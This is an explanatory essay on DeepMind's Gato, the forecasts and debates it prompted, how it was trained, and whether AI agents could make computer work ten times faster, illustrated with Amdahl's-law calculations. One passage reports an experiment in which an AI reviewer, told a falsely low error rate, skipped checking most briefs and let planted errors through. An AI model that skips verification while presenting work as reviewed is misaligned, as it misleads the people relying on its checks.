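# Would a near-AGI system make computer work ten times faster? Gato, computer-using agents and the criteria for near-AGI

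## The claim and what it assumes

Gato is an artificial intelligence model published in May 2022 by DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A single model played Atari video games, captioned images, chatted, stacked blocks with a real robot arm and performed several hundred other tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind extended the method behind large language models from producing text to taking actions.

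None of Gato's tasks was office work, but its release lent weight to the idea that a similar model could take over much of the work people do at computers long before it could do everything a person can. The model would be combined with a plain-language interface for operating computers and tools that help write code. The boldest version of the idea is that computer work would go about ten times faster, and that a system capable of this would be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Researchers dispute the exact criterion for AGI. The parts of the idea come from different people and rest on different evidence.

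In December 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that, for software tasks with easily checked results, the task length at which public models succeeded half the time in March 2026 was between a month and several years of human work. The estimate was much lower for a 90% success rate.

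### Basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights or parameters, that turns an input such as a picture into an output such as a caption. Training adjusts those values in small steps to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded examples of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and the developers' program rewards the successful ones. *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Gato, which learned by imitation, with AlphaGo, which learned largely by trial and error. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

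A token is a small unit of data in numerical form, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image or the press of a button. A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, computes how they relate to one another, and uses the result to predict what comes next. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 are transformers that continue text. Gato's developers also converted images, button presses and the movements of a robot's joints into tokens, so Gato could predict a word or an action.

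An agent is a system that observes a situation, takes an action, observes the result and acts again, in a loop. A program that opens a spreadsheet, finds a wrong total, corrects it and checks the new figure is an agent, but one that translates a single sentence on request hardly qualifies. A generalist model is a single network that performs many different kinds of task with the same weights.

### What people made of Gato

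The most quoted reaction came from Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind. He wrote on Twitter that "the Game is Over" in the search for AGI and that everything now depended on scale, according to a report in The Independent that Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI* reprints. His list of remaining work included bigger models, but also safer and more efficient ones, smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". Some of those are research problems that more chips alone would not solve. De Freitas answered "Far still" when another researcher asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell the machine from a person.

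De Freitas was replying to an opinion piece, The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI* (2022), whose writer looked at Gato and concluded that AGI would probably not arrive in our lifetimes. The writer compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. The comparison is wrong if taken literally, because Gato has one set of weights and no separate games to load. The more serious complaint behind it was that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had built an AI that could learn new things without training. The piece also quotes Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, who says outsiders overrate such a system because they hear that it can both write and move a robot, and suppose that it could easily learn another fifty tasks or make a cup of tea.

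Participants disagreed over the same point in a thread named after the paper, *A Generalist Agent*, on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI. One asked whether it would be fair to call Gato an AGI, if not a superintelligent one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, said yes: "Sub-human-level AGI." In this usage, generality means breadth, so a system can be general even if it performs below people. Another participant objected that Gato only mimicked, because it could not plan by simulating the results of different actions and using them to do better at a task. Others replied that a network trained to predict the next token might learn to plan that way, or proposed "proto-AGI" as a compromise.

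The discussion turned to ordinary work almost at once. In a LessWrong post of 12 May 2022 linking to the *A Generalist Agent* thread, one user accepted Kokotajlo's label and asked how anyone should start a business in such a world. The user expected AI to do things that used to need whole organisations, for example researching patents, labelling their diagrams and filing patent lawsuits. Someone replied that the opposing lawyers would become more efficient too.

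Adept, a start-up, planned to train very large transformers on every kind of interaction with software. A commenter on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* thought that Gato, a far smaller model trained on far less varied data, made this plan look better. Another commenter instead took Gato's modest results as slight evidence for a future with many separate AI services and no single general system.

### How far the forecasts moved

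Metaculus is a website that publishes the median of volunteers' forecasts. Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* there in January 2020. Forecasters predict when a single system will be able to pass a form of Turing test, do well on a school examination and play a video game. People often cite the change in the median forecast in 2022 as a measure of how much Gato mattered.

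The blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) is useful here because its author kept updating it with the median and the date.

| Date of reading | Median forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2022, afternoon | 14 June 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
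| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Anthony |

Gato came out between the April and June readings, so it can account for a shift of at most about three years in these figures. The bigger fall came earlier, according to the writer Scott Alexander, whom the blog post quotes. He reported in April that the median had drifted around the 2040s for a year and then dropped to 2033 within a week. Alexander linked that drop to the releases of the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a study of how to balance a model's size against its training data.

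RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We've Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* reports a much larger shift after Gato, from June 2033 to January 2027. Both accounts could be true if the median moved later again in early May, fell to 2027 in the first excitement over Gato, and had moved partway back by June. But the article doesn't date its readings and garbles Gato's test scores, so the logged figures deserve more trust.

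Some of the movement had little to do with forecasters changing their minds. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a discussion of the April fall, noticed that about 60 new forecasters had joined within a few days, an increase of roughly a fifth, and suspected that publicity had brought them in. The median on a separate Metaculus question, which used a harder definition of AGI, swung even more. *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* gives that median as 2035, about ten years earlier than before the release. According to a later forum comment, it was back at 2043 by that September.

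David Johnston, in a comment on Jotto999's post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), reported moving from a forecast of 2034 to 2026 on the news of Gato. Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game-playing in a single system, since the combination might never become an exciting area of research, so the question could resolve years after the abilities existed. Gato combined the two and removed that doubt. The eight-year revision therefore came largely from the wording of the question, and little from a new view of what AI could do. Kokotajlo, in the same comments, thought that Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only put together components that other researchers had already published.

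The last two rows of the table are further evidence that the question is a poor measure of how much work AI can do. Nothing in the question concerns work, and although AI systems changed greatly between December 2022 and October 2025, the median date at the end of that period was within two weeks of the date at the start.

### Three propositions

The idea that grew up around Gato contains at least three propositions, and each can be true while the others are false:

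- A generalist model of Gato's kind is a workable route to a system that does a large share of computer-based work.
- Such a system would make that work go about ten times faster.
- Such a system deserves the name "close to AGI".

The people quoted above differ on these points. De Freitas believed this route could lead to AGI, given enough scale and several other improvements, but thought Gato was still far from passing a real Turing test. Kokotajlo was willing to call Gato AGI with a qualifier, though it did not speed up anyone's work.

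Much of the argument about the route depends on transfer, which is how training on one task affects performance on another. In the LessWrong thread, the participant who had called Gato a mimic was asked whether bigger versions would eventually automate every job, but only after training on every job. The participant replied that bigger versions would improve steadily, that other methods would overtake them, and that most of the intelligence would lie in the demonstrations and little in the algorithm. If that is right, the route could work, but somebody would have to record skilled people or programs doing each kind of work. With strong transfer, recordings of some jobs would serve for many others.

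An employer would gain as much speed from 600 specialist programs behind one menu as from a single network, provided that the menu picked the right program each time. Speeding up work also isn't enough to make a system an AGI. Spreadsheets made some kinds of calculation far more than ten times faster, and nobody calls them AGI. Conversely, a system could match people across the whole range of intellectual work but run too slowly or cost too much to change office work.

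*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* argues that a forecast earns credit only if people can agree afterwards whether the event happened. It argues that much talk of AGI dates fails this test because the speakers trust that they will know AGI when they see it. "Close to AGI" is vaguer still, since it needs both a definition of AGI and a measure of distance from it.

### What "ten times faster" could measure

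A tenfold speed-up means doing the same work in a tenth of the time, but the figure depends on whether it is measured for a task, a worker or a firm. If an AI system cuts a patent search from ten hours to one, the task is ten times faster. But if searches fill half of the searcher's week, and the letters and meetings in the other half take as long as before, the searcher's output less than doubles. The firm may gain even less, because it has to wait for the patent office and rival firms can buy the same system.

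People rarely gave a unit for the numbers they mentioned in 2022, and the numbers were not large. In the comments under Jotto999's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed a team that used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to become three times more productive. His unit was the team, and in the next sentence he spoke of replacing the three with "a more realistic number".

Christiano's example is of assistance, where people still do the work with help, while the patent post imagined substitution, where the system does the task in a person's place. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tested substitution on difficult tasks from their own job. The researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get AI systems to complete it on their own, and counted only output good enough to use in practice as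 a success. One task was to rebuild the interactive web page for a complex economic model. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, produced a page that worked but had many faults.

That is a failure as substitution, but it may still save hours as assistance if repairing the page takes less time than building one. With assistance, the time a person spends instructing, reading and correcting limits the speed-up, however fast the model runs. If that part takes a fifth of the original time, the task can never go more than five times faster. Substitution removes this limit, but only where the employer is willing to use unchecked work or has a quicker way to check it.

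## How Gato worked and how far it was a route to AGI

Much of the method in *A Generalist Agent* is turning games, pictures and robot movements into tokens that a single transformer can process.

### From data to tokens

Gato's developers converted each kind of data differently:

- They split text into word pieces from a list of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and read the squares from left to right and top to bottom. A square does not get a number from a list. A small image-processing network turns it into a vector, a string of values that the transformer can take in directly.
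- They gave button presses, and other choices from a fixed set, whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- They squeezed continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000 to 33,023.

The numbers for button presses overlap with those for text, so the same number can mean a word piece or a joystick move, depending on the context. Within each step of a game or robot task, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action, and the steps are in chronological order.

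One moment of the block-stacking task shows the whole cycle. A robot arm has to put a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. Two cameras each supply a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which is divided into 64 squares, so the two pictures make 128 tokens. The readings from the arm's joints and gripper add a few more tokens, followed by the separator.

The transformer then gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one token according to those probabilities. Suppose it draws 32,640. Subtracting 32,000 leaves bin 640 of 1,024, which corresponds to about 0.25, the first component of the arm's velocity. The program adds the token to the sequence and the transformer predicts the next component, until they have a complete action of four velocity values and a gripper command. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats, 20 times a second.

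Gato's transformer had a context of 1,024 tokens, the most it could use at once. With 128 image tokens per step, the context held at most seven steps, or about a third of a second of a 20-second task. The developers added a memory mechanism that carried over some older information when they ran Gato, but they had not used it in training.

The short context also weakened the method for specifying Gato's task. Many tasks look alike at the start, so the developers began each run with a prompt, by default the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. In some environments, this covered only a small part of the demonstration. They found that changing the prompt's structure made very little difference, and that a demonstration of an unfamiliar task did not noticeably help Gato perform it.

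### What the network learned to predict

Training made the recorded continuation of each sequence more probable. The quantity it reduced, called the loss, is

L(θ, B) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

Here θ stands for the weights, B for a batch of 512 sequences, b for one sequence in the batch and l for a position in that sequence. The term p_θ is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. The mask m is 1 where the token is text or a recorded action and 0 elsewhere.

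Because of the mask, DeepMind never trained Gato to predict what the screen or the cameras would show after an action, and it left image prediction to future work. This is relevant to the complaint on LessWrong that Gato could only mimic and could not plan. A network may learn something about consequences if that helps it predict an expert's next action, but this loss does not reward it for predicting the consequences themselves.

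The transformer had about 1.2 billion parameters in 24 layers. Training took four days on 256 of Google's specialised chips and covered about 520 billion tokens, counting repeats. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *A Generalist Agent* estimated the price at about $49,000 at public rental rates and calculated that Google's budget for PaLM would have paid for a Gato 106 times bigger. DeepMind kept the model small so that it could respond quickly enough to control a real robot.

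### Where the data came from

Of Gato's 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks, meaning games, simulated bodies and robot arms. The other eight correspond to the eight collections of text and images in the training data. The largest group of control tasks, with 254, involved navigation and similar problems in a simulated 3D world called DM Lab. Control data made up about 85% of each training batch and plain text under 7%. Over the whole run, Gato trained on roughly 35 billion tokens of text, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3.

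Nearly all the control data came from other AI systems. For most environments, DeepMind trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning and then recorded their behavior. The researchers found that it worked well to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the highest score the specialist could sustain. Gato learned from these recordings by imitation alone.

The need for demonstrations is a problem for the idea that a bigger Gato would do office work. A game supplies a score, so a specialist agent can practise against it millions of times and then provide examples for Gato to learn from. In 2022 nobody had a specialist agent for reconciling accounts or preparing a planning application, and few organisations had recordings of people doing such work click by click. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that text and images are easy to collect from the web, but that no dataset of comparable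 size existed for control tasks. They suggested video from YouTube and Twitch as one source.

### What Gato could do

DeepMind scored each simulated task on a scale where 0 matched random actions and 100 matched the specialist. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. In a game where random play earns 20 points and the specialist earns 200, a score of 50 is 110 points. This is a low bar for replacing workers, since an employer would rarely accept work halfway between random and expert.

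Gato's results varied a good deal between groups of tasks. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it scored above 50 on 44 of 45 tasks but above 90 on only three. On BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a simple grid, it reached at least 80% on nearly every level. On the real robot arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 49% for an earlier system trained only for stacking. Gato's replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

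Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. DeepMind also trained a network of the same size only on the 51 Atari games, and it beat the average human in 44. In the other seven, the specialists that had supplied the recordings were also below human level. At this size, training on other tasks as well came with much worse results on Atari. However, the Atari-only network also saw far more Atari data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of sharing one network among many tasks.

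The researchers took the Atari gap as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. They had trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters on the same data, and after any given number of tokens, the larger version did better on average. But this comparison used tasks on which the models had trained. It supports the view that a bigger network can hold more skills, but provides little evidence about whether it would learn a new one.

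### Did one task help with another?

To test transfer, DeepMind left four tasks out of training and then fine-tuned the model on each, training it further on a small number of demonstrations. The researchers compared four models: one first trained on all the other data, one only on data from the same group of tasks, one only on text and images, and one with no earlier training. They used the 364-million-parameter version to save computing time.

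| Left-out task | All data | Same group only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assemble parts with a simulated robot arm | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collect apples in a 3D world | No visible gain over the same group alone | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
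| Atari boxing | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

The first two tasks are evidence for generality because data from other groups helped beyond what related tasks contributed, though neither task uses images. The researchers suggest that photographs helped with the apple task because its simulated world looks fairly natural, and that Atari boxing didn't benefit because it looks unlike anything else in the data.

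In *Gato's Generalisation*, Oliver Sourbut argues from these tests and similar ones on block stacking that fine-tuning is fast if the earlier training included closely related tasks, slow if it did not, and slower still if the unrelated tasks interfered. Sourbut wrote the post as a devil's advocate, but the rule fits the published results well. Four tasks are a small sample, as Sourbut points out, and only one was an Atari game.

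Gato's most impressive case of transfer was on a robot arm. All of its stacking data showed red blocks going onto blue ones. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of a person guiding the arm to put blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained only on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 0.5%. Gato's earlier training clearly helped, but it included hundreds of thousands of stacking episodes, in simulation and on the same kind of arm, so the experiment doesn't show that training on Atari games or captions contributed anything.

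For office work, the equivalent finding would be that practice with one accounting package helps with another. That would be useful, but it is much weaker than the transfer that would let recordings of a few jobs replace recordings of the rest.

### One agent or many in a single file?

Machine-learning practitioners who were unimpressed by Gato saw it as distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what other networks already do. On this view, Gato was little different from a folder containing all the specialist networks, with a script to choose between them. Sourbut suspected that something similar happened inside Gato, with early layers identifying the kind of task the tokens came from and later layers handling each kind more or less separately. Sourbut proposed ways to test this guess, such as checking how easily a simple program could identify the task from the network's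 internal activity.

The objection also matters in practice, because anyone who trains a Gato this way needs the specialists first. For a new task, they could instead fine-tune the closest specialist, which would be smaller and take less compute to run. DQN, which DeepMind had trained to play Atari games a decade earlier, used a network of about a million parameters for each game, a thousandth of Gato's size. By Sourbut's count, it also needed only a quarter as much playing experience per game as the Atari specialists Gato learned from, and it had no demonstrations to copy.

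A good reply to the distillation objection is that the teacher doesn't have to be a network that anyone could use instead. It may be a person, a search program too slow for everyday use, or an agent in a simulation that can read the exact position of every object. DeepMind's data for BabyAI came from a program of this last kind, which had information that Gato did not. A single network that imitates such teachers can work where they can't. People doing office work are teachers in the same sense, so the objection applies less to a Gato trained on office work than to the real one.

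A second reply is that Gato was easy to train. A few years earlier, networks that learned several Atari games at once tended to get worse at each, and researchers designed special methods to prevent this. Gato's developers trained an ordinary transformer on a mix of hundreds of tasks. A participant in the *A Generalist Agent* thread concluded that if developers can build specialist agents for hundreds or thousands of tasks, combining them is now straightforward. Another found it remarkable that adding new tasks did not reduce performance on the old ones. The Atari comparison suggests that this last claim was too strong, although Gato avoided the collapse seen in earlier networks.

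Other AI researchers accepted that a single network could do all this but doubted that it would be the most useful design. They expected separate networks that use one another as tools. In a more careful version of this view, the better design depends on how much data and computing power is available. For any given task, a system assembled from parts does better at first, but a single network later overtakes it. This happens later for harder tasks, so assembled systems would do the hardest work of any period while single networks took over their earlier tasks.

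Competition mathematics later followed this pattern closely. In July 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems after people had translated them into a formal language. At the 2025 Olympiad, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, solved five of the six problems as they were ordinarily worded.

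The disagreement about Gato was therefore largely about what scale would achieve. The critics were right about the published model, in which training on dissimilar tasks helped little. Their opponents expected useful transfer with a larger network and more varied tasks, and no experiment on a model of Gato's size could refute that.

### Forecasts for a bigger Gato

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in the summer of 2022 that the company was already scaling Gato up. By then, participants in the forum discussions had begun to record what they expected from versions 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger, with about 12 billion, 120 billion and 1.2 trillion parameters.

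One participant gave a 95% probability that nobody would build a Gato 100 times larger, and 99.9% for one 1,000 times larger, because developers would first find another way to obtain data. This person gave an 80% chance that a Gato ten times larger, if built, would stop being bad at tasks such as captioning, and a 50% chance that one 1,000 times larger could handle, or quickly learn, almost any problem of about the length it had trained on. Another participant thought a model 10 or 100 times larger probably could not learn to do AI research, and guessed, with great uncertainty, that one 1,000 times larger could.

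The forecast about data has proved the most accurate. Size alone was not the obstacle, since PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was already more than 400 times larger than Gato. Developers later built very large general models, but trained them mainly on text, images and other material that people had already produced. The forecasts about ability at 100 and 1,000 times Gato's size remain untested in their original form, because they concerned a network that learned mostly from recordings of agents.

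More detailed forecasts appeared later in 2022 under the post *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*. Kokotajlo, who had suggested asking specific questions, answered several of them for the next Gato:

- a 75% chance of between 5 and 50 billion parameters, with a context two to four times as long
- a 90% chance of training on a larger set of tasks
- a 70% chance of some transfer, in the sense that for most tasks the model would beat a version trained on that task alone
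- a 90% chance that it would still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than people

How accurate these forecasts were depends on which model counts as the next Gato. If it is RoboCat, the robot-controlling model that DeepMind published in June 2023, the forecast size was too high, since RoboCat's larger version had 1.2 billion parameters, the same as Gato. The forecast of more tasks was also wrong, because RoboCat had 253. A later comment under the post instead named Gemini, which Google released that December with a context of about 32,000 tokens, some 30 times Gato's. Either way, Kokotajlo expected a moderately larger Gato, whereas DeepMind's work split into a narrower robot model and a much larger language-based model.

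Another forecaster under the same post predicted AI abilities two years ahead more accurately than how developers would achieve them. The forecaster expected a model that could search the web, use a drawing program or a debugger from text commands, rank in the top tenth of competitive programmers, and solve some Olympiad problems. By the end of 2024, AI systems could do all of these in some form, though specialised systems did the mathematics and early computer use was unreliable. The forecaster had assumed that these abilities would come from successors to Gato, still trained on games and taught by reinforcement learning where to look for information.

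### What came after, and what survived

Eric Jang, a roboticist at 1X, called RoboCat the sequel to Gato in *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023). Jang guessed that DeepMind had narrowed its focus to robots because it was very unclear whether training on Atari games and pictures had helped Gato control the robot arm. Jang concluded that engineers should start with data closer to the target whenever transfer fails to appear.

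Transfer did appear with the narrower data. RoboCat controlled several kinds of arm, some simulated and some real, with one set of weights, and training on the different robots together improved the results. The model produced one token for each number an arm needed per action, so it could output four tokens for one arm and six for another. RoboCat also learned to predict tokens for future camera images, which Gato's mask had ruled out. In DeepMind's tests, this mattered more for new tasks than for familiar ones.

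DeepMind also tested whether general knowledge of images could replace experience with robots. The researchers took 59 vision networks that others had trained on internet-scale data, fine-tuned each on the robot tasks, and chose the best two for closer study. These did reasonably well in simulation but very badly on real robots compared with RoboCat. Jang concluded that real robot data would stay valuable, but warned that results in this field are fragile. In one task, inserting gears into a board, a RoboCat model's success rate rose from 38% to 64% when the researchers fixed the board in the centre of the workspace. Jang would expect different results if another laboratory repeated the project with a bin of a different size.

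Google DeepMind's later agents combined the two sources of knowledge. Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, adds training on robot actions to Gemini 2.0, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses Gemini in an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image, with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Both do similar things to Gato, but they get most of their general knowledge from a language model, whereas Gato had to learn nearly everything from its 604 tasks.

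The agents that now carry out long software tasks differ more from Gato but keep its basic format. A transformer takes in a mixed sequence of instructions, observations and earlier actions, and produces the next action token by token. As with Gato, the same weights are used for very different tasks, and developers begin by training the network to predict recorded tokens.

They changed most of the rest. Text, which had made up less than 7% of Gato's training batches, became the main material of the first stage. Developers then added reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming problems. "A Generalist Agent", the paper that introduced Gato, states that Gato could in principle have been trained this way too, but that it was trained only by imitation for simplicity. Reinforcement learning removes one limit of imitation, because a model that learns from its own successes can go beyond its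 demonstrations. However, it is better suited to tasks whose results a program can check, and much office work cannot be checked that way.

Instructions in words replaced demonstrations as the usual way to set a task, and much longer contexts let an agent keep a whole document or a long record of its own actions in view. A language model can run a program, search a database or click a button by writing a short command, so developers do not need a new set of tokens for every device. The researchers who had expected networks to use one another as tools were partly right, because a single general model decides what to do and hands calculation, search and other specialised steps to separate programs.

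## What a tenfold speed-up requires

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to jobs such as the patent searcher's, in which searches go ten times faster but letters and meetings take as long as before.

### The part of the job that stays slow

Suppose a share p of someone's working time goes on tasks that AI makes s times faster, and nothing else changes. Call the old working time 1. The other tasks still take 1 − p, while the faster ones now take p/s. The speed-up for the whole job, known as Amdahl's law, is therefore

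1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − p), so a tenfold speed-up is impossible unless p exceeds 0.9.

| Share of time affected (p) | Whole job, if s = 10 | Whole job, if s = 20 | s needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 1.9 times | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 4.2 times | Impossible |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 6.9 times | Impossible |
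| 0.95 | 6.9 times | 10.3 times | 19 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 times | 16.8 times | 11 |

The share p refers to the working week before AI, which is easy to confuse with the week after AI is adopted. An analysis by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours with a coding agent and four in meetings. If the agent makes the coding four times faster, the same work would have taken 20 hours without it, 16 of coding and four of meetings, so the researcher is 2.5 times faster overall. But if coding took up half the day before the agent arrived, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.6.

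Few occupations come near p = 0.9 through computer work alone. Epoch AI had a language model classify the tasks in a large US database of occupations, and it classified about 34% as tasks that people could do remotely. Only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classified as remote. Task counts are a rough guide to hours, but they suggest that most workers could not become ten times faster without robots or a change in what the job involves.

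### Delegating a task

For a task that someone hands to an AI agent, s depends on how much human time is left. The person writes the instructions, reviews the result and, if it is not good enough, does the task after all. If q is the chance of success, the expected human time is

instructing + reviewing + (1 − q) × doing it oneself

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, use a similar formula. The table applies it to a task that takes a person 60 minutes.

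| Instructing | Reviewing | Chance of success | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 6 min | 0.80 | 21 min | 2.9 times |
| 3 min | 6 min | 0.95 | 12 min | 5 times |
| 2 min | 3 min | 0.99 | 5.6 min | 10.7 times |

In the first row, failures account for 12 of the 21 minutes, so a more reliable agent helps a great deal. But even a perfect agent would leave nine minutes of instructing and reviewing, which limits the speed-up to 6.7. For a tenfold speed-up, all the human time, including the average time lost to failures, has to fit into six minutes, so the person also has to explain and check the work faster.

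The formula overestimates the time needed when a bad draft is worth repairing. If repairs take 15 minutes, the first row falls from 21 minutes to 12. The formula also assumes, too optimistically, that six minutes of review always reveals whether the work is right. This is plausible for a program with a good set of automatic tests, but much less so for a legal memo whose cited cases somebody has to read.

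### Errors that nobody catches

An error that the reviewer misses makes the work look faster, because nobody spends time redoing it. Suppose the reviewer in the first row misses one failure in four. The expected time drops from 21 minutes to 18, an apparent speed-up of 3.3. But one task in 20 now goes out with a mistake. If each mistake later takes up five hours of someone's time, that adds 15 minutes to the average task, and the true speed-up is 1.8.

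The tenfold speed-up is also sensitive to missed failures. If the reviewer misses half of the 1% of tasks that fail, and each takes ten hours to fix, the average time per task rises to 8.3 minutes and the speed-up falls to about sevenfold.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, which is 15 times faster than writing the brief by hand but leaves both wrong figures in it.

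Lijo also works out how much checking is worthwhile. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but ten hours to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, a better model saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors, because a sensible worker checks less. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves only about 11.5 minutes of checking.

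In this model, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes per task at first but lose 33.5 minutes overall once later repairs are counted. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using briefs of which 30% contained a planted wrong figure. When given the true error rate, the reviewer caught every wrong figure. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with errors. The prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave.

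### Many agents, or no reviewer

The delegation formula leaves out the agent's running time. Suppose the agent in the 5.6-minute case needs half an hour. If the person waits, the task takes 35.6 minutes and the speed-up is 1.7. If the person starts other tasks in the meantime, six or seven agents are enough to fill the day, and the person completes about ten times as many tasks as before. Each task still takes more than half an hour from start to finish. More agents would not help, because the person has no time left to instruct them or check their work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where producing more code with agents does not increase the capacity to review it.

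According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Yet over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So agent-workdays are a poor measure of how much faster the researchers worked.

Several agents can also share one project, but only if it divides into independent parts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding agents gave almost no speed-up on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Even on tasks that divided easily, the teams' speed-up was well below the limit set by Amdahl's law.

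Another option is to stop reviewing. If giving instructions takes two minutes, the 60-minute task then takes 30 times less human time. But no failures are caught, and if 1% of tasks fail and each failure takes up ten hours, the average rises to eight minutes per task, about the same as with the imperfect reviewer above. An employer also has to know that failures are this rare before dropping the review. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind of work and finding no errors.

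*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that human effort grows in proportion to a task's length as long as some of the task's decisions need human judgment. People have to specify those decisions, inspect the output and correct mistakes, and a task twice as long requires about twice as much of each. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but total effort stops growing with task length only when an agent can handle the whole task.

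Full substitution therefore avoids some of the limits on assistance. If a one-sentence instruction can start a month of reliable work, there is no fixed limit on the human time saved. The time needed to finish the work then depends on the agent's speed, the price of computing and any steps outside the computer.

Liang acknowledges that the sharp divide between partial and full automation follows largely from the assumptions. One high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions, and automatic tests can check a long program without anyone reading it. An agent that learned during a task would also need less guidance towards the end. These exceptions to the assumptions apply to much software work, so human effort there may grow more slowly than the task even before full automation.

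### Time saved and value gained

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work. In practice, people do more of a task when it takes less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, with each document or change taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes a day.

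The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 33%. The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 50%. METR argues that the gain in value lies between these two figures if people choose their tasks well and judge correctly how much AI helps with each. The extra code changes have some value, but the engineer did not previously think them worth an hour each.

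The gap becomes much wider with larger speed-ups. In one of METR's versions of the example, the value of a day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. If AI made code changes 100 times faster, the engineer could produce four documents and 400 code changes a day. The old tasks would go about twice as fast, the new tasks about 50 times as fast, and the value of the day would rise exactly tenfold. A company could truthfully report any of these three numbers as its speed-up.

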